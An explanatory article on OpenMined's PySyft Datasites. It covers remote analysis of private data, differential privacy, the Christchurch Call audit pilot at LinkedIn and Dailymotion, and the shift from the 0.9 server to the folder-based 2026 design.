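# PySyft Datasites: remote computation on private data for outside researchers

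## The access problem and PySyft's first answers, 2017–2023

A Datasite is a place where an organisation keeps private data, or a private AI model, and lets outsiders run computations on it without seeing it. It is part of PySyft, free Python software from the non-profit foundation OpenMined. The tutorial OpenMined's *PySyft* likens it to "a website, but for data". Unlike a website, which sends its files to the visitor's browser, a Datasite gives visitors only the answers to their questions about the files. In PySyft 0.9, the 2024 release, a Datasite was a server. In the 2026 version, according to the documentation hosted by Mintlify, it is a folder on the owner's computer.

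The tutorial goes through the basic cycle with a dataset on breast tumours. A researcher wants to compare the average radius of the cell nuclei in benign and malignant tumours. The owner has put two versions of the data on the Datasite: the real one, which the researcher cannot open, and mock data, which has the same columns but made-up values. The researcher writes a short Python function, tries it on the mock data until it runs, and submits it as a code request that names the exact data it may touch. The owner reads the code and approves or denies it. After approval the code runs on the real data, and the researcher downloads two averages. In the fuller procedure of OpenMined's *Part 3*, a later tutorial, the owner also inspects the result before releasing it. (The demonstration server approves every request automatically, which OpenMined admits is an over-simplification.)

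### Three routes to an audit

Hospitals and statistics offices could use remote computation on private data, but OpenMined has promoted it most for external audits of AI, where an outsider wants to check what a company's system does. Auditors have traditionally had three ways to get access. *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, describes the drawbacks of each.

The auditor can take a copy of the model, but running it may require a lot of computing power and engineering time. The copy can also come to differ from the production model, leaving the auditor to test something the public no longer uses. The owner has a bigger worry because, as OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* put it in June 2023, it is almost impossible to enforce what people do with your information once they have it, even if they signed a confidentiality agreement.

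The auditor can instead work on the company's premises. OpenMined gives the example of the US government's research data centres for official statistics. A researcher with "special sworn status" enters the building without any electronics, does the analysis on a secure computer, hands the code to an employee and leaves without the results. If the project passes review, the employee runs the code and sends the output on. This protects the data well, but it limits who can do an audit, and where and when. The visitor must also use the host's computing resources and follow its rules.

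The remaining option is an API built by the company, a fixed set of commands that outsiders can send to its servers. OpenMined granted that this is cheap and scales when many researchers want variations of the same query. But the company decides which questions the API can answer, and it can reject a new kind of question by citing the cost of adding support for it. If every researcher wants something different, the company would have to hire engineers for each project.

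Andrew Trask, who leads OpenMined, argued that all of these problems have one source. In his *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he wrote that the risk comes from the miscellaneous data and trade secrets researchers might see while getting an answer, rather than from the answer itself. He compared a better arrangement to a sniffer dog, which finds drugs without anyone searching the bag. If audits could work this way, Trask wrote, the only remaining decision would be whether a specific question deserves an answer. That still leaves a lot to settle, because a company may well fear the answer too, and in PySyft the company approves the question.

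### Structured transparency and structured access

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) set out the theory behind the sniffer dog example before the audit proposal was made. It defined a system as structurally transparent to the extent that it "enforces a desired information flow", meaning that the parties agree in advance who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. In a secret ballot, an ancient example, everyone learns the total but not how their neighbours voted.

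They split the problem into five parts. Input privacy means someone can process information without seeing it, as a postal service carries a sealed envelope. Output privacy means the recipient cannot work backwards from the result to the inputs, so a published hospital statistic does not reveal a patient's data. Input verification lets the recipient check that the information comes from a source they trust, as a signature on a letter does. Output verification lets someone check the processing itself, as a tax auditor checks that a company's payroll followed the tax code. Flow governance determines who can change the arrangement; their example was a safe-deposit box that needs several keys.

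Without special technology, these parts conflict with one another. Trask and colleagues illustrated this with a driver's licence. A doorman needs to know only whether a guest is old enough, but the guest has to show the whole card, because a birth date cut out of a licence proves nothing. They called this the bundling problem. The underlying copy problem is that whoever receives information can reuse it at will. Bringing in a trusted inspector to look at everything adds another party who could misuse what they see. Trask and colleagues hoped that cryptography and related tools would ease these trade-offs. They acknowledged that the tools are "morally agnostic", since a company could use perfectly encrypted data to train an algorithm that manipulates its users.

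Structured access resembles structured transparency but addresses a different problem, the misuse of AI systems. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed that developers offer controlled, arm's-length use of a model instead of handing out copies. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. Approved customers could generate text with it through an API, under rules against uses such as spam, but never held the model. Structured transparency governs what people know about a system, while structured access, in Shevlane's account, also governs what they can do with it. He thought that withholding selected information works for facts like medical records but fails for dual-use software, because a user who knows enough to run a model for good ends also knows enough to run it for bad ones.

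The two ideas overlap when an outsider wants to study a private model. Shevlane suggested that a researcher could upload a tool that automates the analysis, and the developer could run it on the model and send back the results. This process is almost the same as the PySyft cycle, and OpenMined later described its scheme as structured access that the user can customise.

### Why hiding the raw data is not enough

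Keeping the researcher away from the data protects only input privacy. Suppose a video platform lets a researcher count how many people in its log watched a certain extremist video, and the answer is 41. The researcher then asks for the same count without one named person, and the answer is 40, which reveals that this person watched it. The researcher never saw a row of the log, and each request looks harmless on its own, so an owner who reviewed them a week apart could easily approve both.

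The standard defence is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006. The definition, as given in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026), concerns a randomised procedure M that takes a dataset and produces an answer. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible answers,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

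Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A small ε (epsilon) means strong protection, and at zero the answer would contain no information about the data.

For counts, the usual method is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is the sensitivity of the query divided by ε. Sensitivity is the most that one record can change the true answer, which for a count is 1, so at ε = 0.5 the scale is 1/0.5 = 2. The variance of Laplace noise is twice the square of its scale, here 8, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.8.

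If the researcher tries the trick again, the two answers might be 43.1 and 38.6, or 39.2 and 41.7. Each has its own independent noise, so the variances add up to 16 and the difference between the answers has a standard deviation of 4, which hides the true difference of 1. *Unexpected Information Leakage of Differential Privacy Due to Linear Property of Queries*, a 2020 paper, describes this as the basis of the method's security, which requires the noise to vary far more than one person's record can change the answer.

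Privacy losses add up across queries, so the two counts together use a privacy budget of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Anyone else in the log is included in both counts and can lose the full 1. The named woman loses only 0.5, because the second count excludes her whether or not she watched the video. This guarantees that someone who knew the rest of the log and initially saw a 50 percent chance that she had watched it could end up at most 62 percent sure.

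The budget matters because repeating a query lets the researcher average out the noise. If the researcher could ask for each count 100 times, with fresh noise every time, the difference between the two averages would have a standard deviation of only 0.4, and the researcher could start to detect the missing viewer. That would use a budget of 100. The owner therefore sets a total in advance, and the software refuses further queries once a researcher has used it up.

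The added noise makes results less accurate, especially for small groups. Noise of 2.8 is an error of about 7 percent on a count of 41 but is negligible on a count of 41,000. Trask acknowledged in a footnote to his Senate statement that on a platform with very few users, it can be hard to mask individuals and still study the group. He added that the most influential AI systems have immense numbers of users. Even on those systems, though, an audit may study a small group, and the relative error then depends on the size of that group.

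### From Duet to the domain server

PySyft began as software for training neural networks. Its code repository dates from 18 July 2017, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. That October, Sun Yin (2017), in *Why OpenMined is Becoming a Role Model for Open-Source Projects*, described OpenMined as a project on encrypted and decentralised AI. Ryffel, Trask and colleagues (2018), in *A generic framework for privacy preserving deep learning*, combined differential privacy with federated learning, in which a model trains across several machines that each keep their own data, and with secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs. They tested the framework on two small standard datasets and reported that it slowed the work considerably.

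By 2020 OpenMined had moved to a simpler case with Duet, a tool that connected one data owner to one researcher. OpenMined's *Duet & OpenGrid* describes a session. The owner starts it from a Python notebook and sends the researcher a code to join. The researcher sees a list of the owner's datasets and receives pointers to them, which behave like data in the researcher's notebook but contain none. When the researcher sums a column through a pointer, the owner's machine does the calculation and returns another pointer. To see the number, the researcher must submit a request with a reason, and the owner accepts or denies it.

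All this took place during a video call, "under the watchful eye of the data owner", in the words of OpenMined's *Privacy-Preserving Tech*. The owner could also write rules to answer requests automatically. In OpenMined's *Duet Demo*, the researcher trains an image classifier on the owner's machine and repeatedly requests the training loss, a measure of how well training is going. A rule denies all these requests, so the progress report prints a question mark instead of the loss. The rules recognised a request by the name the researcher typed in, so they gave little protection against a researcher who lied.

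*Syft 0.5* (Hall, Jay and colleagues, 2021) presented this system as a general platform for structured transparency and tried it on a harder problem, in which one party held secret images of handwritten digits and the other held a secret model to classify them. The image owner ran the model's first layers, encrypted the intermediate result and sent it to the model's owner, who finished the computation on the encrypted numbers. Handing more layers to the image owner cut the time from 4.17 seconds to 97 milliseconds but revealed more of the model. Output verification relied almost entirely on trust in whoever had vouched for the model's owner.

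Duet's main weakness was that the data owner had to be present. OpenMined noted that this ruled out any project longer than a call and made work across time zones difficult, and it planned to make data "always available" on a server that could enforce the owner's limits by itself. This server became the domain server, also called a domain node, the direct predecessor of the Datasite. Owners loaded their data onto it and gave researchers accounts, and the server tracked each researcher's privacy budget separately for each person in the data. OpenMined's *General terms* gives the example of 500 patients and 10 researchers, which requires tracking 5,000 separate epsilons.

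OpenMined's *Remote Data Science Part 3* gives an example of the privacy budget in PySyft 0.6. A laboratory has the COVID-19 test results of ten people, and a visiting scientist wants to know how many were positive. The scientist starts with a budget of 100, has the server publish the ten results with noise, and adds them up. This uses 12.45 of the budget, and no human approves any step. The example is a toy, and its numbers are not suitable for real use because, under the formula above, an epsilon of 100 allows a factor of e^100, a number with 44 digits, which is effectively no protection.

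It was still unsettled how far software could replace the owner's judgement. Ostrowski, Ingerman and Vala (2022), in *Bridging communities*, announced a joint platform between PySyft and Google's federated learning software, and acknowledged that the platform did not yet have the component that would enforce an owner's policies. At a meeting whose notes TensorFlow (2022) published that October, someone asked who checks whether a computation on the domain server is acceptable. The options given in reply ranged from the owner approving each request by hand to the server requiring differential privacy, enforcing a budget and scanning the code for suspicious operations, such as attempts to reach the file system.

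### The 2023 audit proposal

In June 2023, OpenMined proposed the domain server as a replacement for the three traditional routes. The auditor would write code freely, as if holding a copy, while the owner would keep control, as with on-site work or an API. OpenMined called the result a "flexible query API" because each approved piece of code in effect adds a new command.

The accompanying tutorial shows how an outsider can audit a log of prompts and responses from GPT-2, an old OpenAI language model. The owner launches a domain server and uploads the log together with a mock version. The auditor registers, writes a function that scores the responses for toxicity, tests it on the mock log and submits it. The owner reads the code, runs it on the real log, inspects the result and puts it on the server for the auditor to download. The code adds no noise, so output privacy depends entirely on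 the owner's inspection.

OpenMined started with a log instead of the model because a log records how people used the model, which testers would otherwise have to guess. But a log doesn't record what happens after the user leaves the product, such as whether a streaming service's recommendation led someone to lose a night's sleep. To study such effects, OpenMined wanted to combine the company's data with data from others, such as hospitals, inside secure enclaves, which are chips that let others verify what software is running on them.

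The proposal laid out five setups of increasing complexity, and the tutorial covered only Setup 1. OpenMined acknowledged that the auditor never sees the assets and so has to trust that the owner has not faked or swapped them. This is a bigger problem for an audit than for medical research, because the owner is the party being audited. A company with something to hide could upload a cleaned-up log. It could also deposit a made-up number, since the tutorial has no step in which the auditor checks that the result came from the approved code. Setups 3 to 5 were meant to add layers of verification that would make cheating very difficult by Setup 5, but in June 2023 they were still planned for later posts.

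## The Christchurch Call pilot at LinkedIn and Dailymotion, 2022–2024

By the time OpenMined published its audit proposal in June 2023, it already had money and partners to try the idea at real companies. Both came through the Christchurch Call, a commitment by governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Jacinda Ardern, then prime minister of New Zealand, and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, launched it in May 2019, two months after a terrorist killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques and streamed the attacks on Facebook. A New Zealand government report found that online content had helped to radicalise him. Members of the Call promised, among other things, to review whether their algorithms steer people towards such content.

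Outsiders had little means of checking social media recommender algorithms. In September 2022, Ardern told her cabinet that a "dearth of independent research" on these algorithms was holding the Call back, according to *Christchurch Call Research Partnership* (2022), a set of papers from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC). She asked for NZ$917,000 to help OpenMined build a tool to overcome the regulatory and commercial obstacles to such research. Experts at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body, had been looking for a platform willing to host it. GPAI's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* describes a year of talks with several companies, often with governments as go-betweens.

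### The launch and the loss of Twitter

That same month New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft announced the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (Hearn, 2022), a repost of the announcement, gives the cost as about US$1.5 million over nine months. OpenMined would build the software, try it on synthetic data and then let trusted partners use it on real data. Microsoft pledged $500,000 (*Expanding our commitments to countering violent extremism online*, Microsoft, 2022). New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2022), pointed out that Facebook and Google were not part of the initiative.

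Twitter had the most important technical role. Its machine-learning ethics team had published a study of how the platform's algorithm amplified political content, and outside partners were to repeat that study remotely, without receiving the data. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* presented the study as a perfect example of the research its tools should make possible. Repeating it would also have been a good test of the software, because the original results were already public. A different result would have indicated a problem with the method or the data.

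Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and soon fired Vijaya Gadde, the executive who had spoken for the company at the launch, along with people from the ethics team. Victoria University of Wellington's *What does Elon Musk’s Twitter takeover mean for the Christchurch Call?* (2022) concluded that the whole team New Zealand had planned to work with was gone and that the September plans were unlikely to produce results. Twitter stayed in the Call, and the NZ Herald quoted a New Zealand official welcoming confirmation of the company's support after Macron met Musk.

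It is less clear whether any of the Twitter work went ahead. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, mention a collaboration with Twitter in the first phase but describe no results from it. OpenMined's own list of deployments includes only LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and the French video platform Dailymotion. Most likely, outside researchers never ran code in the Twitter project, so the planned replication did not happen.

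### What the platforms supplied

The pilot ran on domain servers, as OpenMined called Datasites at the time. Four external researchers, three in the United States and one in Britain, sent queries to both platforms. The first researcher compiled descriptive statistics for the others to build on. This phase ended on 11 November 2023, according to *OpenMined*, the case study on the British government's website. In it, OpenMined warned that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without help from OpenMined staff, so the pilot did not test whether a company could run the software alone.

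A technical report by Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia followed in October 2024. All four also co-wrote a later paper, *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025). *Private Map-Secure Reduce* describes the pilot again with more numbers and lists the four under OpenMined. The detailed results therefore come from OpenMined, which makes PySyft.

LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows. According to OpenDP, a project that develops differential privacy software, each row held the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session. Researchers could therefore study what LinkedIn put first, but not lower-ranked posts or posts that the algorithm considered and left out.

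Dailymotion provided 10 million records of video recommendations. The records linked a video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithms recommended it, and to a "suggestiveness score", the company's own measure combining signals of sexual and violent content.

### One request at Dailymotion

The best-documented request of the pilot concerned the suggestiveness score. Dailymotion first loaded its data onto the server and gave the researchers mock data. The researchers then proposed studying the relationship between a video's suggestiveness and how much the algorithms amplify it. They submitted their code with an explanation of exactly how it would answer the question. Dailymotion's data governance team reviewed the request by hand, as it did every query, and allowed the code to run on the real records.

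Beers and Toner summarise the pilot as finding that Dailymotion's algorithms do not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content. Wagh and colleagues add that the platform used three algorithms. The main one, responsible for 77 percent of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of scores, while the other two recommended only videos with scores below 0.5. Wagh and colleagues suspected that Dailymotion had separated the content on purpose, to protect advertisers' brands or comply with regulation.

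That is a finding about a production system that outsiders could hardly have made by watching the site. But it depends on Dailymotion's score. If the score misses some kinds of violent video, the analysis misses them too, and the researchers could not check by viewing a sample of the private records. A log of recommendations also leaves out any video that the algorithms never recommended. An algorithm that never recommended half of the suggestive videos and treated the rest normally might therefore look neutral in such a log.

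The move from mock to real data went less smoothly at LinkedIn. Wagh and colleagues write that the queries would have been impossible without mock data, but that it was sometimes misleading. The mock data was smaller and cleaner, and its values followed a bell curve, while the real data had long tails and many outliers. The researchers had to learn what the real data looked like through repeated requests.

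This matters more under differential privacy than in ordinary data analysis. Suppose a researcher wants to total a quantity that never exceeds 50 per row in the mock data. The noise depends on the most that one row can change the total, so the researcher has to cap each value at a maximum chosen in advance. With a maximum of 50 and an ε of 0.5, the noise scale is 100. If real values go up to 5,000, the researcher can keep the maximum and get a total that is too low, or raise it to 5,000 and get a hundred times as much noise. Finding out which is better takes further queries, which use up the privacy budget.

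### Who got the exposure

The most quoted result is about how evenly the platforms spread attention. Wagh and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item gets the same exposure and approaches 1 if a single item gets all of it. They also calculated the share of exposure that went to the top tenth of items.

| Recommender, as reported by Wagh and colleagues | Gini coefficient | Share of the top 10% |
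|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranker | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% |
| Dailymotion, main algorithm | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, second algorithm | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% |

OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* summarized this as the top 10 percent of Dailymotion's videos receiving 75 percent of recommendations. That figure applies only to the main algorithm; for the second, it is 48 percent. At LinkedIn, the AI ranker appears slightly less even than the traditional one, but the error ranges overlap, so there may be no real difference.

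The gap between the companies is large and probably real, but it is weak evidence that LinkedIn's algorithm is fairer. People on a professional network mostly see posts from their own contacts, which spreads attention over many posts however the algorithm ranks them, whereas a video site can show the same popular clip to millions of strangers. To separate the algorithm's effect from the product's, a researcher would need to know what else each user could have been shown, and LinkedIn's data included only the post the algorithm selected.

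The same problem affects the other LinkedIn result. Technology, finance and law had two to three times as large a share of posts as of US employment, while service and government work had a smaller share of posts than of employment. Wagh and colleagues present this as evidence that the system can uncover subtle algorithmic biases. But lawyers and programmers may use LinkedIn more than cleaners do, in which case a feed in random order would show the same skew.

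None of these results is about radicalisation, which was the reason for the initiative. OpenMined's summary of the report used job postings across industries, suggestive videos and the comparison of fairness between platforms as its examples. But the pilot's sponsors had said at the launch that it would build and test a tool and would not by itself explain what algorithms do to people. The data would still have been of limited use for studying radicalisation, because such a study has to follow people over months and across platforms, and find out what they did afterwards. Chen and colleagues proposed extensions in that direction, including research on how content spreads between platforms and additional data on real-world effects.

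### Who enforced the privacy budget

Published accounts differ on how the pilot protected users. The British government's case study describes one system for both platforms, in which all results were differentially private and PySyft automatically enforced a privacy budget set by the data owner. According to OpenDP, LinkedIn's data managers set the budgets, but LinkedIn required the researchers to write their own differentially private queries with OpenDP's library. Wagh and colleagues agree that the noise in LinkedIn's results came from OpenDP, and write that the privacy policy on the server automatically enforced the budget for each request. They also write that Dailymotion did not require differential privacy and relied on manual approval.

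These accounts fit together fairly well for LinkedIn. The company chose the limit, the researchers' code added the noise, and the server tracked how much of the limit had been used. This would also match OpenMined's *Getting Started with Differential Privacy in PySyft*, which describes PySyft as a platform without built-in differential privacy. It is unclear how much the automatic part did, and whether a LinkedIn employee also had to check that the researchers' code added the required noise. For Dailymotion, the case study's claim about a budget on all results conflicts with the later, more detailed account. Wagh and colleagues mention a differentially private calculation of the Gini coefficient there, but the researchers may have chosen that method without the company requiring it.

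None of these accounts gives an epsilon, so the strength of the protection is unknown. A strict limit would have made the LinkedIn study only slightly less accurate. If the 70 million rows were spread evenly over the study's 18 industry categories, each category would have about 3.9 million. Even at an ε of 0.01, the noise on a count would typically be about 140, or less than 0.01% of that count.

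An owner would also need to say whether ε applies to a row or to a person. Each row at LinkedIn was a session, and one person can have many sessions. If the noise hides a single row at an ε of 0.1, someone with 200 sessions has a total ε of up to 20, which is very weak protection. Hiding a whole person takes much more noise. An owner could therefore truthfully report an ε of 0.1 while its most active users had almost no guarantee.

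### Are privacy, security and trade secrets still good reasons to refuse?

OpenMined concluded from the pilot, in the case study, that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers to external oversight of AI systems". Beers and Toner are slightly more cautious, writing that companies can no longer use these concerns as conclusive excuses.

The pilot's evidence is strongest on privacy. LinkedIn and Dailymotion let outside researchers analyse records of real users' activity without seeing individual rows. Beers and Toner report that this made extensive legal review unnecessary, and OpenMined says it freed the researchers from legal liability for data they never held. These are practical gains, since legal review can delay a project for longer than the analysis takes. However, Wagh and colleagues report that the data was already anonymised, so the companies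 did not rely on the software alone.

There is less evidence about security. The servers ran on the companies' own cloud infrastructure and, at least at Dailymotion, an employee read the code first. Neither OpenMined nor Wagh and colleagues describe anyone trying to attack the system, for example by hiding a few users' records in what looks like an ordinary average. A security team would want to see such a test before admitting researchers it had less reason to trust.

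Intellectual property is the hardest case. The researchers worked with logs, not the models themselves, so the pilot provides little evidence of how a company would react to a request to examine its model. Differential privacy doesn't help much either, because it protects individuals and a trade secret is often a general pattern. Dailymotion was willing to reveal that one algorithm handled 77 percent of its traffic. A company that considered such a figure secret could protect it in this system only by denying the request.

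A data owner can also use its veto to avoid embarrassment. Both platforms in the pilot had volunteered, and they decided what data to load and could refuse any question. Dailymotion approved a question about suggestive videos, but the pilot did not show whether it would have approved one about extremist videos. Published audits can therefore make a platform look better than it is, even if every number in them is correct, because the public sees only the questions the platform allowed.

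*Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, by Imana and colleagues, proposes a rival design that gives researchers less freedom but more direct access to the algorithm. Platforms would give auditors limited access to their relevance estimators, the components that predict how relevant a piece of content is to a user. A log reflects the algorithm's choices along with everything else that shaped the feed, such as who was online and what they had posted. Relevance scores come directly from the component being audited, which would avoid the problem with the LinkedIn results. Protecting privacy has a drawback here too, because it increases the number of samples an audit needs. For the fairness measure in the paper, the increase is typically fourfold and at most 6.34-fold. An audit that would otherwise take 1,000 samples would typically need about 4,000, which seems manageable for a large platform.

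PySyft and access to relevance scores both require the platform's cooperation. PySyft is better for questions that nobody thought of in advance, and relevance scores are better for testing whether the algorithm itself treats groups differently.

### The legal argument

Beers and Toner concluded that the remaining obstacle is legal. They work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which OpenMined names among its early funders, so they are not entirely impartial about the software. But their main point is about its limits: OpenMined's process has so far always let the owner reject a question, and they note that many owners may be less willing than those in the pilot.

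They want two changes in the law. The first is a safe harbour to protect auditors from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. Auditors without official access have to use public data or try to rebuild the algorithm themselves. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, a summary of research by Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, these workarounds expose auditors to legal retaliation and make their analyses less robust. The Oxford researchers contrast this with finance, where regulated auditors have a right to the information they need.

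The second change would require companies to accept important research that they would rather decline. Beers and Toner give the example of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA), which US senators proposed in December 2021. It would make social media companies open internal data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation, a federal research agency, had vetted. The act was still a proposal when Beers and Toner wrote in early 2025.

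The European Union already has a law of this kind, the Digital Services Act of 2022. Article 40 lets a national regulator require the largest platforms to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks. A platform can object that this would endanger its security or trade secrets and propose another way of providing the data, but the regulator decides. OpenMined has suggested that its approach could help platforms comply, and a server like the one at Dailymotion would be an obvious alternative to offer. The regulator would then make the final decision about which questions should be answered. The platform would still load the data, though, and the pilot's setup, OpenMined's simplest, had no protection against a platform cleaning up its log first.

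## How a Datasite works, from the 2024 server to the 2026 version

In mid-2024, after the pilot at LinkedIn and Dailymotion, OpenMined released PySyft 0.9 and started calling its domain servers Datasites. Most of the change was in the name, although OpenMined's *When data sharing is a Problem, PySyft 0.9 is the Solution* promised several new features. In OpenMined's instructions for version 0.8.5, *Perform data science on data that remains in someone else's server*, users launch a "node" and log in to a "domain" with the same two commands that they use to launch and log in to a Datasite in 0.9. The 0.9 documentation still lists "domain" as a type of server.

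Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pysyft* lists mostly small changes between 0.8.8 and 0.9.0: a way to reset passwords, faster syncing between servers, bug fixes and a link to a new documentation site. Larger changes to syncing and custom endpoints came earlier, in 0.8.7.

PySyft 0.6 enforced privacy budgets automatically, but according to OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies*, an owner who wants one on the 0.9 server has to program that rule.

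### One request on the 0.9 server

OpenMined's *Code API (.code)* uses a three-row table as its example of a request. The owner uploads two versions of an asset, PySyft's word for a single item of data. The real table has the values 1, 2 and 3 in column A and 10, 20 and 30 in column B. The mock has 1, 2 and 1 in column A and 20, 10 and 20 in column B. A researcher who opens the asset sees the mock table and a message that they don't have permission to access the private data.

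The researcher writes a function that adds up each column, tries it on the mock, and gets 4 and 50. Before submitting it, the researcher attaches two policies, rules that the server enforces once the owner has approved the code. The input policy, ExactMatch, ties the function to this one asset, so nobody can get code approved for a harmless table and then run it on a sensitive one. The output policy, SingleExecutionExactOutput, lets the function run only once. Owners can also write their own output policies, for example to allow ten runs or release only certain parts of the result.

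The function has to contain everything it needs, including constants and imported packages, because it will run on another machine. It can return numbers, tables and a few other types of object, including raw bytes such as a chart's image file. The researcher can first test the function on a temporary server that imitates the owner's but uses only mock data. After the researcher submits the request, its status is "pending".

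OpenMined's *Part 4* shows the owner's side, using a request to train a classifier on the breast tumour data. The owner reads the code and runs it on the mock data, where the classifier gets 59 percent of the test cases right, as it did for the researcher. The owner then runs it on the real data, where it gets 97 percent right. Both times PySyft displays a warning that the code came from a user and "could be UNSAFE". After seeing the result, the owner can approve the request or deny it with a reason. If the owner approves, the researcher can download the result, which is 6 and 60 in the small-table example.

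The mock data was good enough to test the code but, as at LinkedIn, a poor guide to the real data.

### Two servers and an air gap

In the simplest arrangement, one server holds both the real and the mock data, and researchers connect to it directly. Anyone who broke into that server, or stole a researcher's password, would be close to the real data. OpenMined's *Datasite Server* therefore also describes a two-server arrangement. The low-side server holds only mock data and can be open to the public. The high-side server holds the real data and has no connection to the low side. The names come from computer systems for classified information.

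Researchers submit code to the low side. The owner opens a syncing tool that lists the differences between the servers, then reads the new code and chooses what to copy to the high side. After running the code there, the owner copies the result back to the low side. Sharing a result automatically approves the request. Logs have a separate tick box because they can also contain private information. Researchers on the low side can only collect results. They cannot run the code themselves, according to OpenMined's *Requests API (.requests)*.

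OpenMined's *Syncing API (.sync)* demonstrates this with two requests. One adds up a list of numbers, and the other, named "malicious_user_code", returns the list itself. The owner ignores the malicious request, so it never reaches the high side. But it has the same policies as the harmless one, with one named asset and a single run, so PySyft's standard policies would have allowed it. The owner's review of the code is the only safeguard in the example.

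The air-gapped arrangement has some risks, although *Datasite Server* lists them as "None". The air gap makes it much harder to break in from outside, but an approved result still gets out, along with anything hidden in it. In the syncing demonstration, the owner's program also logs in to both servers at once, so they are less isolated than they would be with complete physical separation, even though they have no direct link. OpenMined called syncing a beta feature that might be unstable, and the notes for version 0.9.1 repeated OpenMined's warning against running pilots on private data without its help.

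### Endpoints for models

An owner can upload a model as an asset, just like a dataset. But a large production model usually runs on its own system, and the owner may not want to copy it to another server. PySyft's custom endpoints are meant for such cases. An endpoint is a command that the owner adds to the Datasite, and it can call a system elsewhere. PySyft calls it a "twin" endpoint because it has a private version and a mock version.

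The release notes mention examples for BigQuery, Google's database service, with a fake BigQuery for testing the endpoints without the real service. A company could set up a language model the same way. The private version would send a prompt to the model and return its answer, while the mock version would return made-up text. An auditor could write code that sends 10,000 prompts and scores the answers, test it on the made-up text, and ask the company to run it on the model.

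This gives the auditor the model's answers but not its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The answers are enough to measure how often a model gives dangerous advice. To study what happens inside the model, the auditor would need the owner to write an endpoint that exposes its internal activity, and would again depend on the company to decide which commands exist.

### The 2026 version: a folder instead of a server

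OpenMined has since replaced the server with a much simpler design. *PySyft v2*, the introduction to OpenMined's code repository as of July 2026, describes owners and researchers exchanging files through Google Drive. A Datasite is now a folder on the owner's computer, identified by the owner's email address. Permission files in its subfolders determine who may read or change what. Researchers' requests, now called jobs, arrive in one queue folder, where the owner can see them all.

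The introduction gives an example using census data. The researcher asks to connect, and the owner accepts. The owner creates a dataset from a mock file and a private file, and syncing gives the researcher the mock file. The researcher writes a script that measures the length of the data and submits it as a job. The owner approves the job and runs it on their own computer, where the command that found the mock file during testing finds the private file instead. The owner then syncs the answer back to the researcher. The example has no step for inspecting the answer, because the owner runs the job with a setting that shares its outputs with the researcher. A careful owner would leave that setting off until they had inspected the answer.

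A related package works with SyftBox, OpenMined's software for syncing such folders through a relay server instead of Google Drive. The package's 0.4 versions kept private datasets in a subfolder of the Datasite. According to PyPI's *RDS*, version 0.5.0 moved them to a separate directory that never syncs. This is a sensible change because a mistake in a permission file can no longer cause them to be uploaded.

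"PySyft v2" is the name of the design, not a version number. Users install a package called syft-client, which is at version 0.1.116 according to *Syft-client*, its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The software is changing quickly, with 40 releases between 8 October 2025 and 2 April 2026 listed in PyPI's *recent updates for syft-client* (2026). Development of the old server seems to have stopped. Its last stable release was 0.9.5, and Ecosyste.ms lists nothing after a beta of 0.9.6 from around mid-2025. An organisation that wants the server's stronger separation would therefore have to rely on software with no recent updates.

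### What the owner gains and loses

The new version is far easier to set up. For a robust 0.9 Datasite, OpenMined recommended Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and the full installation came with a database, file storage and networking tools. A small research group might need an engineer to set this up. With syft-client, the owner installs one package and logs in with a Google account. The owner and researcher don't have to be online at the same time, so the researcher can submit a job while the owner's laptop is closed.

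The 2024 server could handle more work than the 2026 version. It ran one request at a time by default, but the owner could queue requests, add workers and let researchers split a large computation into parts. In the 2026 example, everything runs on the owner's own machine. That is fine for counting rows in a census file, but the machine would need access to much more computing power to audit a large AI model. The new design does make it easy to send the same script to many owners and combine their results.

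The biggest loss may be in how well jobs are isolated. OpenMined says that jobs run in "sandboxed Python virtual environments". A Python virtual environment keeps each project's packages separate, so that two projects can use different versions of the same package. It does not stop a script from opening other files on the computer or sending them over the internet. The sandboxing would have to do that, and OpenMined does not explain in its introduction what the sandboxing consists of. Without such protection, a malicious script that gets past the owner's review could read the private data and upload it without going through the job's output.

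The full 0.9 installation could run code in containers, which give a program its own file system, and code on an air-gapped high side would have had no internet access. A virtual environment on a laptop that syncs with Google Drive has neither protection by default. It is safer for owners of sensitive data to run jobs on a dedicated machine or in a container without internet access.

### What a reviewer can miss

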